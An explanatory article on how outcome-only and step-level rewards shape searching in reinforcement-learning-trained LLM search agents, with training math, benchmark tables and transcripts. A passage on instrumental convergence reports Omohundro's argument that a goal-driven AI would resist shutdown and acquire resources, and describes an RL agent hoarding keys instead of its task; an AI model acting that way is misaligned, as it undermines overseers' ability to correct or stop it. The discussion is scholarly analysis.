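# Outcome-only and step-level rewards for search actions in AI research agents

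## Search agents, their rewards, and the idea of an instrumental habit

A search agent is a language model that uses a search engine while it works on a question. It reasons in writing, sends a query, reads the results, searches again if needed, and then answers. Developers build such agents because a language model's stored knowledge has gaps and errors and includes nothing newer than its training data. An older remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, typically fetches documents once and has the model answer from them. A search agent must also decide whether to search, what to ask, and when it has read enough.

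Reinforcement learning is now a common way to train those decisions. The agent makes many attempts at a question, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Some developers reward only a correct final answer, while others also reward each search that finds something useful.

The choice between outcome-only and step-level rewards matters in practice because one may train better agents than the other. It also bears on an older theoretical claim that agents with very different goals will tend to gather information, because information is useful for almost any goal. An agent that learns to search without any reward for the searches themselves looks like a small, observable instance of that tendency, but it takes some work to decide whether it is one.

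### One question, two searches

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript of an agent answering a question about the rapper XXXTentacion: where is the home of the company that distributed the single "Revenge"? The agent first writes that it needs to find the company, then searches for it. The search engine returns an encyclopedia passage about a mixtape of the same name, which Empire Distribution released. The agent accepts this company without commenting that the question was about the single. It then writes that it still needs the company's location, searches for "Empire Distribution location", reads that the headquarters are in San Francisco, and correctly answers "San Francisco, California".

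A prompt instructs the model to put its reasoning, queries and final answer inside separate pairs of tags. When the model closes a query tag, a program pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine, adds the top passages to the text and lets the model continue. Jin and colleagues' system retrieves three passages at a time from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a message that the action was wrong and needs rethinking. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a fixed limit on actions.

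The prompt tells the model that it can call the search engine when it lacks some knowledge, and that it can search any number of times. So the prompt suggests searching from the start, even to an agent whose training never rewards a search.

### How training turns attempts into habits

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, describe the loop in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is all the text so far: the question, the reasoning, the earlier queries and the passages. An action is a decision such as sending a query or giving the final answer. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next action.

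Because the model chooses its words partly at random, several attempts at the same question will differ. One may search twice and get it right, while another may stop at the first passage and guess a city. Training compares attempts using the advantage, which is how much better an attempt or a step did than some baseline. The raw reward is a poor guide because a right answer provides no new information when the agent always gets that question right. A positive advantage makes the actions more probable next time, and a negative one makes them less probable. The two algorithms behind most of the systems in this field differ in where the baseline comes from.

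Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes it from the other attempts. The agent makes a group of G attempts at one question, with rewards r_1 to r_G, and the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that two attempts out of five are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. Had only one attempt been right, its advantage would have been +2. If all five are right, or all five wrong, there is nothing to compare and the group teaches nothing. A variant of GRPO that Lin and colleagues describe, DAPO, filters out such questions for this reason.

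Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the expected reward from the text so far. In the simplest version, the advantage of an action is the reward eventually received minus the critic's estimate at the time of the action. The critic uses extra memory and needs a warm-up period, but its estimate can change during an attempt. Both algorithms also limit how much a single update can change the model's probabilities, and both penalise drift from a reference copy of the model.

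### What the reward pays for

An outcome-only reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The standard example is Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues), which gives a reward of 1 if the answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A format reward depends on whether the model uses the required tags or tool-call syntax, regardless of content. Search-R1 omits this reward because its models already followed the required structure. A step-level reward applies to an individual search or reasoning step within the attempt. The standard example is StepSearch, which rewards each search according to the new information it brings in and deducts for redundancy.

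The literature uses these labels more loosely. Lin and colleagues classify a system named IKEA under outcome-level rewards, although its reward for a right answer decreases with each retrieval the agent made. This rule scores the attempt as a whole, so it is not a step-level reward, but it is not outcome-only either, because two equally correct attempts can receive different rewards. That difference is important when asking whether searching itself was rewarded or penalized.

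Even when a developer only wants the right answer, the usual reason for step-level rewards is credit assignment, the problem of deciding which steps of an attempt to reinforce or weaken. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on training agents with sparse rewards, describes the difficulty as tracing one reward at the end back to the few decisions that produced it. A second transcript from Jin and colleagues shows what can go wrong. The question asks for the birthplace of the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious". The agent's first query finds Britney Spears, and its second finds her birthplace, McComb, Mississippi. Although it already has the answer, the agent sends a third query for the location of McComb, Mississippi, before answering correctly.

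Under GRPO with an outcome-only reward, every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, because the formula above has an index for the attempt but none for the step. If the attempt's reward is above its group's average, training reinforces the unnecessary third query as strongly as the essential second one. PPO can separate the two if its critic is accurate. For example, if the critic predicts a reward of 0.4 before the second query and 0.95 before the third, a final reward of 1 gives the second query an advantage of 0.6 and the third an advantage of 0.05.

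The opposite error occurs too. Another agent, asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, found a passage stating that the album was self-titled and that people often call it "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the attempt earned no reward even though the search was good.

Outcome-only rewards don't necessarily teach the wrong lesson, because errors of this kind tend to average out over many attempts. If a certain sort of useless query is just as common in right attempts as in wrong ones, the rewards encouraging it and discouraging it roughly cancel. Training then puts no steady pressure on the agent to drop the query, so the agent can keep making it as long as it doesn't get in the way of right answers. The noise also gets worse as attempts get longer, since a single reward has to cover more decisions.

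An alternative to rewarding individual steps is to keep the single final reward and divide it more finely. *Self-Credit* (2026) has the agent write summaries of its own work with citations to the turns that mattered, compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same question, and uses the comparison to strengthen the advantages of the cited turns. On difficult search questions, it beat the strongest earlier methods its developers tested. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) makes the same distinction, between methods that redistribute a signal derived from the outcome and methods, such as reward shaping, that supply a related signal of their own. Only the second kind can reward a search in an attempt that would have failed with or without it.

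### The question sets and the score

Most of the experiments use multi-hop questions, in which the answer to one part is needed to look up the next. The questions come from four datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The usual score is exact match (EM), the share of questions for which the agent's final answer equals the reference answer. EM is easy to compute and unambiguous, but it is also strict, as the Weezer case shows.

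Baseline figures from Jin and colleagues suggest that a single lookup is not enough for these sets. They tested a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small open-weight model, with no search and with one round of retrieval. On Natural Questions, a set of mostly one-step questions, retrieval raised exact match from 13.4% to 34.9%. It raised the score from 18.3% to 29.9% on HotpotQA, from 12.0% to 20.8% on Bamboogle, and from 3.1% to only 5.8% on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the score fell from 25.0% to 23.5%. A single lookup often misses the second fact because the model can't search for the headquarters of Empire Distribution before learning that Empire Distribution is the company in question.

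### Why information is useful for almost any goal

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a precise version of the claim that information helps with almost any goal: on a standard theory of rational choice, free information never lowers expected utility. The expected utility of an act is its average payoff, with each possible outcome weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of Good's result in Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

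Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a bet that pays a dollar if the horse Red Rum wins and loses a dollar otherwise. Suppose you give the horse an even chance, so betting and not betting both have an expected value of zero. A tipster offers you a free forecast. You think the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse has an 80% chance of winning if the forecast is a win and a 20% chance if it is a loss. If you listen first, you will bet only after a forecast of a win, with an expected gain of $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60. You expect that forecast half the time, so listening is worth $0.30.

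The general proof runs along the same lines. Let Cr(h and p) be your probability that hypothesis h is true and that the observation turns out as p, and let a(h) be the payoff of act a if h is true. Good's inequality is

Σ_p max_a Σ_h Cr(h and p)·a(h) ≥ max_a Σ_p Σ_h Cr(h and p)·a(h).

On the left, you choose the best act separately for each result of the observation, while on the right you choose one act for all of them. Choosing separately cannot do worse, since you could always choose the same act each time.

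The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever you observe. Suppose you already give Red Rum a 90% chance of winning, and the tip could move you to 95% or down to 70%. You will bet either way, so the tip is worth nothing, and if it costs five cents, buying it leaves you five cents worse off. An agent that has just read that Britney Spears comes from McComb, Mississippi, is in the same position. Its next query has no value unless there is a real chance that the next passage will change its answer.

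One condition of the theorem is that the observation must not alter the facts on which the payoffs depend. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that strategic games can violate this condition, so that extra information lowers expected utility. In a simpler example from Ahmed and Salow, an unmarked clock face has one hand and sixty possible positions, and you can read it only to within one position either way. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the hand is on an odd number, or a similar bet on even. Without looking, it is rational to decline both. But if the hand is at 53, a look leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those are even, so you buy the even bet and lose. If the hand is on an even number, you buy the odd bet and lose as well. Taking the free look therefore loses you 60 cents every time. The example depends on a disputed view of what a rough glance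 tells you, as Ahmed and Salow acknowledge.

Good's reasoner also updates perfectly on whatever it reads, but language models do not, and irrelevant passages can mislead them. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the model did slightly worse with a free lookup than with none, the kind of result that the theorem rules out, in expectation, for an ideal agent. The value of searching for a real agent is therefore partly an empirical matter that depends on the search engine and on how well the agent reads.

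### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off, and it would try to acquire resources, because more resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, and argued that some things raise the chance of success for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom includes many kinds of information among these things, but notes that an agent has no such reason to gather knowledge that is useless to it or takes too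 many resources to gather.

Critics dispute the step from "useful for many goals" to "pursued by many agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. Agents have several goals at once, and some of these rule out actions that would serve the others. The objection has less force against looking up a record label, which nobody considers wrong, than against seizing power over humanity, which is Thorstad's real target. Even so, the usefulness of an action does not establish that an agent will take it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence thesis by asking what an agent with randomly drawn final goals would have reason to do, and assumes throughout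 that the agent maximises expected utility. A model trained by reinforcement learning need not be such an agent. It may never work out that searching serves its goals, and training may simply have made queries more probable in texts that resemble the training questions.

### Useful means, habit, end in itself

Jin and colleagues read the third query in the "Curious" transcript as self-verification: the agent had enough to answer and checked anyway. They may be right, and such checking can be reasonable. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It keeps recounting them because each recount slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded, and it has nothing better to do. Similarly, when searches carry no penalty, a search that adds almost nothing can still help an agent reach its goal.

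The same query could also come from habit. The agent had trained partly on HotpotQA, where several searches often helped, and may have learned to send another query before answering whether or not it needed more information. This would be the beginning of an instrumental habit, a disposition to gather information that an agent learned because gathering served other goals, and that carries over to new tasks, including some where it no longer helps. Finally, the agent might have come to read passages for their own sake, even where doing so serves no other goal. One superfluous query about Mississippi is not enough to conclude this, but nothing in the transcript rules it out.

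To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change the situation. If the search engine starts returning junk, an agent that searches only because searching helps should cut back once that is evident. A habit of searching should persist after it stops being useful, possibly for a long time if unnecessary queries aren't penalized, and should weaken when further training penalizes them. If the agent treats searching as an end in itself, the behavior should hold up better under a penalty. The agent would give up right answers to keep reading, and if one route to information closed, it would look for another.

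Thorstad recounts a case from a much simpler setting that seems to go this far. Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, and in places with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a language model would do the same, since any current model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. This is a reasonable but limited ground for doubt, because what a model writes about a strategy is weak evidence of what training has disposed it to do. The agent may also have had only a strong habit of picking up keys, which would look much the same until someone penalized the agent for collecting them.

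The first question is whether outcome-only or step-level rewards train the better search agent. The second is which reward produces searching that is better evidence of an instrumental habit. If a developer rewards every useful search, that reward already explains why the agent searches. An agent rewarded only for right answers may have taken up searching because it led to them, but there are two other possible explanations. The prompt had suggested searching all along, and a reward for the answer reinforces every query on the way to it, including the third one about McComb.

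## Search-R1: rewarding only the final answer

When Jin and colleagues released Search-R1 in March 2025, it was unclear whether rewarding only the final answer could teach a model to search sensibly. Other developers had mostly prompted models to search or trained them to imitate worked examples of good searching, which are hard to collect in large numbers. Search-R1 instead gives the model a template, a question and a search engine, then assigns each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

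### Template, training questions and masking

The template is a short paragraph of instructions placed before every question. The model must reason whenever it gets new information, may use the search engine, and may answer directly once it needs no more information. Jin and colleagues did not tell the model that it had to search or reflect on its work, because they wanted to observe what training would produce without those instructions.

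The program sets a limit of four actions, and the longest transcripts in the paper contain four searches followed by an answer. Within that limit, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 regardless of the number of searches, and the training settings do not discount the reward for delay.

The training questions come from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the model is trained on both one-step and multi-hop questions. Five other question sets appear only in the final tests. The main experiments use PPO for 500 training steps.

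One technical choice turned out to matter a great deal. The text of an attempt mixes words that the model wrote with passages that the search engine returned. If training treated all of this text alike, a right answer would push the model towards writing the Wikipedia passages itself. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the passages. For each token (a word or a piece of one) that the model wrote, let ρ be the ratio of its new probability to its old one and A its advantage. Training maximises the average, over those tokens only, of

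min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A).

Since ε is 0.2, the clip function keeps the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so making a good token more than 20% more likely brings no further gain. The average excludes tokens from the passages. These tokens still affect what the model writes next, but the model is not rewarded or penalized for them. The seven-billion-parameter base model averaged 43.1% exact match over the seven test sets with this mask, compared with 34.3% without it.

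### Results

The table gives exact match, in percent, for seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. TriviaQA and PopQA are two further sets of mostly one-step questions.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no training | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| One round of retrieval | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
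| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 53.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 (PPO, base model) | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

The third row is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of training on the same questions, but with no search engine. It shows how much the model gains from training alone. Training without search helps more than a single lookup on three of the multi-hop sets, but the average is still only 27.6%, more than 15 points below Search-R1.

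Search-R1's gain comes from combining search with training, since access to a search engine did not help the untrained model. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) put an untrained model through the same loop and got an average of 17.2%, slightly worse than the same model without search. As one would expect, Search-R1 improves more over a single lookup when questions are multi-hop, adding more than 22 points on Bamboogle compared with about 5 on TriviaQA.

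Rejection sampling also uses only the correctness of the answer, but takes less compute. Developers collect the model's own successful attempts and train it to imitate them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, list a score of 34.8% for this baseline, a figure they took from the Search-R1 paper. So the final answer can be a useful signal without reinforcement learning, though a good deal less useful than with it.

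The 43.1% figure is uncertain. Search-R1's paper also reports 37.3% for the same base model and algorithm in another set of results. Xu and colleagues got 40.3% when they repeated the experiment, and wrote that they could not match the published figure. Still, the lowest of these scores is almost 7 points above the score for a single round of retrieval.

Retrieving more text per search does not always help. Jin and colleagues trained the base model with one, three and five passages per search, and it averaged 37.5%, 43.1% and 40.0%, respectively. They suspect that a single passage often lacks the needed fact, and that irrelevant passages among the five mislead the model and may make it less likely to use what it retrieves.

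The Search-R1 paper also tracks a smaller model, the three-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2, as it trains on Natural Questions alone. For the first 100 steps, the model's attempts became much shorter as it dropped filler words, and its reward rose only slightly. Between steps 100 and 130, length and reward both rose steeply. The model made more valid searches as it learned to call the search engine, and the returned passages made its attempts longer. After that, the length settled at around 500 tokens, while the reward rose slowly as the queries improved.

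This curve is good evidence that the reward for correct answers drove the searching, because searches and correct answers became common at the same time. The template had offered the search engine from the first step, but that was not enough to get the model to use it well.

### How training reinforces a search that nothing pays for

Under GRPO, training can make searching more likely even though the reward contains no term for it. Jin and colleagues use groups of five attempts in their GRPO runs. Suppose that three attempts search and two answer from memory, and that only two attempts, both of which search, are right. Each right attempt again gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The advantages add up to about +1.63 for the attempts that search and −1.63 for those that don't. Training therefore makes the model more likely to send a query when it chooses between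 searching and answering at once.

The example generalises. Let k attempts search and n answer from memory, with G = k + n. Let a_s be the share of searchers who are right, a_n the share of non-searchers who are right, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The searchers' advantages then add up to

S = (k·n / G) · (a_s − a_n) / σ.

In the example this is (3·2/5) · (2/3 − 0) / 0.49, or about 1.63. (Search-R1's version of GRPO also divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens the model wrote, so S is only an approximation to the push on the first choice.)

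The formula implies that training favours searching exactly when searchers do better than non-searchers on the same question. If the searchers read misleading passages and the others remembered the answer, S would be negative and training would discourage searching. An agent trained on questions it could answer from memory might therefore learn to search less.

Second, S is zero if the model never searches. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes does, so a model that never sends a query will never learn that queries lead to right answers, however large the reward.

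Third, S is also zero if the agent always sends at least one query, so the reward no longer pushes it towards or against searching in general. The reward can still favour better queries over worse ones, and two searches over one if the second improves the answer. But it neither encourages nor discourages an extra search that neither helps nor harms the answer.

Xu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model with an exact-match reward and one fixed template, and varied only the algorithm. On the one-step question sets, the PPO agent averaged 1.96 searches per question. The GRPO agent averaged 1.03, and an agent trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that uses neither a critic nor a group average, averaged 1.02. Over all seven sets, the three agents had similar accuracy, between 42.2% and 43.7%, so the PPO agent's extra searches on easy questions had no visible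 benefit.

Xu and colleagues attribute redundant searches to errors in PPO's critic, which they think fails to penalise them. Critic errors can only partly explain these searches, because the reward itself does not penalise them, and even a perfect critic would give them an advantage of about zero. If three agents with the same reward can differ by a factor of two in how often they search, an agent's search count is a poor measure of what its reward encouraged.

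### Good queries in failed attempts

In the group of five, one searcher was wrong, and its advantage of −0.82 applies to every token it wrote, including queries that may have been good. In one transcript from Jin and colleagues, the agent is asked who directed a film that starred Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in *Bonanza*. Its first query identified the actor as Ray Teal. Its second, for a film with both men, returned only Cochran's biography. It sent the same query again and got the same passage. It then tried a query naming Sam Peckinpah, though no passage had connected him with the film, and gave Peckinpah as the answer. The right answer was Louis King. In a GRPO group where another attempt succeeded, training would discourage the query that found Ray Teal as much as the repeated one.

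This is common, as Deng and colleagues found when they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Natural Questions. They counted the opening query of a wrong attempt as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a right attempt at the same question. By training step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts opened with a correct query. The model assigned these opening steps less and less probability as training went on, until the probability collapsed after about step 120 and the model began to write nonsense.

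Errors in credit assignment did not average out over many attempts here, as they may in other cases. Deng and colleagues trace the problem to the similarity between right and wrong attempts. When both open with nearly the same query, training that makes the wrong attempt less likely also makes the right one less likely. This downward push is strongest where the model already gave the wrong attempt a low probability, so each fall in confidence makes the next one larger. The share of valid searches stayed nearly constant until shortly before the collapse, which suggests that the agent still tended to send queries but was getting worse at writing them.

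They leave the reward unchanged and add a penalty to the training objective that applies whenever an update lowers the probability of a whole action, such as a query, in an attempt with a zero or positive advantage. With this penalty, the average for the seven-billion-parameter base model under GRPO rose from 35.0% to 48.0%. So the algorithm caused some of the damage that might be blamed on an outcome-only reward, and developers can repair that part without rewarding individual searches.

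### The template and the model's earlier training

The reward is outcome-only, but the template also leads the agent to search. It supplies the first searches, without which S would stay at zero. It also specifies that the model should search when it lacks knowledge, which is much of what one might hope the agent would discover.

Search-R1's results depend on the wording of its template. When Xu and colleagues replaced the template with one that drops the instruction to reason before acting, the average score rose from 40.3% to 42.2%, and the HotpotQA score from 36.1% to 42.7%. Training under the original template was also prone to a failure in which the model produced more and more empty thinking tags and its performance collapsed. Both templates tell the model it can search as often as it wants, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agent would search without being told this.

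Earlier training is harder to rule out. A base model learns from an enormous amount of text, some of which may well show people or programs using search engines. Qwen2.5's training data is not public, so outsiders cannot check. It would be surprising if the model had invented short keyword queries from nothing in a few hundred steps.

Developers give instruction-tuned models extra training in following instructions, which likely includes examples of tool use. Jin and colleagues found that these models start with higher rewards and learn faster than base models, but that the base models catch up. In the PPO scores that Deng and colleagues list, the seven-billion-parameter base model scored 43.1% and the instruction-tuned one 38.5%. So instruction tuning speeds up learning, but the agent does not need it to perform as well. Whether the agent needs pretraining is unknown, because no one has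 trained a search agent without it.

### ReSearch and R1-Searcher

*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) often appear alongside Search-R1 as examples of learning to search from outcomes. Both train without worked examples and mask the retrieved text. Their rewards differ from Search-R1's, as does the reward in Search-R1++, a revised version by Xu and colleagues.

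| System | Reward for the answer | Reward for format | Reward for searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1 for an exact match | None | None |
| ReSearch | F1 score | 0.1 for correct format if F1 is zero | None |
| R1-Searcher, stage 1 | None | 0.5 for correct format | 0.5 for one or more searches |
| R1-Searcher, stage 2 | F1 score | −2 for incorrect format | None |
| Search-R1++ | F1 score, less 0.1 for giving no answer | None | −0.1 for no search |

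The F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words. It equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. If the reference is "San Francisco, California" and the agent answers "San Francisco", exact match gives 0 and F1 gives 2·2/(2 + 3) = 0.8.

ReSearch's reward is close to Search-R1's, but includes a small reward for correct format. This can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. If all five attempts are wrong and two have the correct format, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are again +1.22 and −0.82, as large as for right answers. So on hard questions the agent trains on format alone. This doesn't reward searching, because a direct answer in the right tags also earns the format reward. If anything, it discourages searching, because each query is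 another chance to get a tag wrong.

Chen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on MuSiQue, using a prompt that offered a Wikipedia search tool. The average number of searches per attempt still rose throughout training. The larger models at first wrote long answers from memory. Their responses shortened over the first 20 steps and lengthened again after about step 60, much as in Search-R1. These lengths exclude retrieved passages, so the later growth came from text the models wrote. The searching also carried over to other datasets. On Bamboogle, which was not used in training, the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.4%, compared with 24.8% for the best prompting-based method.

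A transcript from Chen and colleagues shows an agent recovering from a bad search. It had looked up the politician Martín Ramírez Pech and found passages about a different Martín Ramírez, who died in 1963. It wrote that it had made a mistake, added "political party" to the query and went on to find the right answer. Chen and colleagues point out that they neither prompted the agent to reflect in this way nor specifically rewarded it for doing so. But the model had 32 billion parameters and was already instruction-tuned, so it may already have been able to do this before they trained it.

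Unlike Search-R1, R1-Searcher starts with a stage that ignores whether the answer is correct. In this stage, which uses 350 questions, the model earns 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format. A model that sends one well-formed but useless query and then answers incorrectly still earns the full reward. The second stage, which uses 8,148 questions, replaces the reward for searching with a reward for the answer.

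R1-Searcher's first stage directly rewards searching, so the system is not outcome-only. Song and colleagues call both stages "outcome-based", which is loosely accurate because no one grades the individual queries. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes the first stage correctly, but a summary table in another survey, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), classes the reward as outcome plus format, the same label it gives ReSearch. That label omits the reward for searching, which is the part most relevant to why the agent searches.

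Search-R1++ also departs from the outcome-only design. When Xu and colleagues trained with F1 alone, the agent gradually stopped answering, since giving no answer and giving a wrong one both earned zero. Adding two penalties, one for not answering and one for not searching, stopped this and raised the average from 39.1% to 42.9%. Because Xu and colleagues introduced the penalties together, it is impossible to tell whether the one for not searching helped. The penalty for not answering addresses the failure directly and might have been enough. With both in place, a correct answer earns 1 if the agent searched first and 0.9 if it answered from memory.

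In R1-Searcher's first training stage, the agent receives the same reward for one search as for eight, the maximum, so it has no incentive to search more than once. In the second stage, Song and colleagues found that training on harder questions led to more searches per attempt. The search reward had ended by then, so it cannot explain this increase. The first stage gave the agent its initial habit of calling the search engine, and the reward for answers shaped how the agent used it.

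One model, the eight-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, needed the first stage's reward for searching. When Song and colleagues skipped that stage, the model never used the search engine and answered from memory. This would be expected if it searched so rarely at the start that training had almost no searches to reinforce. The penalty of −2 may also have discouraged searching, since a malformed query could lose twice as much reward as a perfect answer would earn, and a model could avoid that risk by never searching. The smaller Llama models in Search-R1 faced no such penalty, and at least the base version learned to search without being rewarded for it.

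## What happens when the search engine is useless or good retrieval earns a bonus

The Search-R1 agent trained with a search engine that usually helped. If it learned to search because searches led to right answers, then training with a worse engine should change how much it searches, and training with a useless one should stop it from searching. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this two months after Search-R1 in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They also tried a bonus for good retrieval, a reward for correct format, and a different kind of starting model.

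### Training with good, weak and useless engines

Jin and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO four times, changing only the search engine and using the same questions and copy of Wikipedia as Search-R1. The first engine returned passages at random. The second, an older method called BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The other two use E5, which converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then ranks passages by similarity. The exact version compares the query with every passage, while a faster version, HNSW, compares it with only some of them and sometimes misses the best match.

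The listed settings for this experiment include no format reward or retrieval bonus, and the exact E5 agent's scores are nearly identical to those of the outcome-only Search-R1 agent. So the reward was very probably for correct answers alone. In the table, recall measures how well each engine finds relevant text, and both scores are percentages averaged over the seven test sets.

| Engine | Recall | Exact match | Searching during training |
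|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.0 | 24.1 | Soon stopped |
| BM25 | 17.6 | 35.2 | Kept increasing |
| E5 (HNSW) | 26.1 | 37.9 | Settled at a moderate number |
| E5 (exact) | 30.4 | 43.0 | Settled at a moderate number |

The agent trained with random passages in effect learned to do without search, and it scored slightly below the 27.6% that the same model reaches when trained with no search engine.

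The reason the agent stopped searching is less obvious. Jin and colleagues point out that the passages did not help solve the problem, but an outcome-only reward does not discourage a search that merely fails to help, as the formula for S implies. So searching probably made the agent answer some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Irrelevant passages can mislead a model, and each query uses up one of a limited number of actions. The penalty for drifting from the original model may also have favoured answering directly.

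BM25 is a worse search engine than E5, yet it led to more searching. This makes sense if the reward responds to the value of one more search. If each search finds the needed fact with probability p, independently of the others, the nth search is the first to succeed with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1). With a strong engine, say p = 0.8, a third search adds only 0.032 to the chance of having found the fact. With a weak engine, say p = 0.3, it adds 0.147. With random passages, p is about zero, so searching isn't worthwhile.

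Real queries are not independent. In one set of transcripts, three agents were asked which Hells Angel stabbed and beat someone at a 1969 rock concert. The agent trained on random passages did not search, placed the killing at Woodstock and answered "Manson". The BM25 agent learned from its first search that the concert was Altamont. It then sent two nearly identical queries, which both returned the same passage about fossil insects named after the Rolling Stones, and gave a wrong name. The exact E5 agent sent the whole question as its query, received a passage about the killing and correctly answered "Alan Passaro". Some of the BM25 agent's extra searches were therefore repetition. PPO agents can also learn to send unnecessary queries for reasons unrelated to the engine. Jin and colleagues report no repeat runs that would show how much the search counts vary by chance.

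Accuracy closely followed retrieval quality, even where the usual ranking of the search engines reversed. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, BM25 had higher recall than the HNSW version of E5 (21.6% against 14.6%), and the agent trained with BM25 was also more accurate (37.0% against 28.7%).

In another experiment, they trained a three-billion-parameter model on subsets of the training questions, ranging from one question to 10,000. With one question, the agent never developed meaningful search behaviour, and it averaged 14.3% under PPO. Presumably it could memorize the answer and had no need to search. With 100 or 1,000 questions, it learned to search stably, and the averages rose to 29.5% and 37.3%, respectively.

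Making the task gradually harder does not necessarily stop a model from searching. *ZeroSearch* (2025) describes training with a simulated search engine, a language model that writes the documents itself, while the task gets steadily harder. The number of calls a small Llama model made to the engine first fell sharply, as the model learned the correct format and dropped redundant calls. The number then rose along with the reward and levelled off, although the difficulty was still increasing.

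Under an outcome-only reward, training therefore teaches the agent to search more if further searches improve its chance of a right answer, and to stop searching if they don't. The instruction offering the search engine is not enough by itself to keep the agent searching.

### How a finished agent reacts to bad results

The agent that gave up searching when the engine returned random passages was still in training, so the rewards could reduce its searching over as many as 600 steps, each with a batch of 512. A finished agent's weights no longer change, so if its search engine breaks, it has to notice the problem from the text in its context. The engine experiment does not show whether it would.

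Jin and colleagues swapped search engines after training, but only among engines that work. They tested the BM25 and E5 agents on 512 questions with each of those engines and with Google. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Google raised the average from 25.9% with exact E5 to 58.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it made little difference (31.3% against 29.5%). The agents could benefit from a better engine than the one they had trained with. None of these tests used random passages, and the results do not include search counts.

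Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) come closer to the missing test in *DeepStress*. They took a seven-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent, already trained with rewards for both format and correct answers, and replaced its search engine with a language model that wrote one passage per query. When every passage was about an unrelated question, the agent's wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. The agent almost never commented on the quality of the documents. The number of searches also changed noticeably on HotpotQA, one of the two question sets, and probably rose. Across the three kinds of bad document tested, the agent's average cost per question, which counts both text and searches, nearly doubled.

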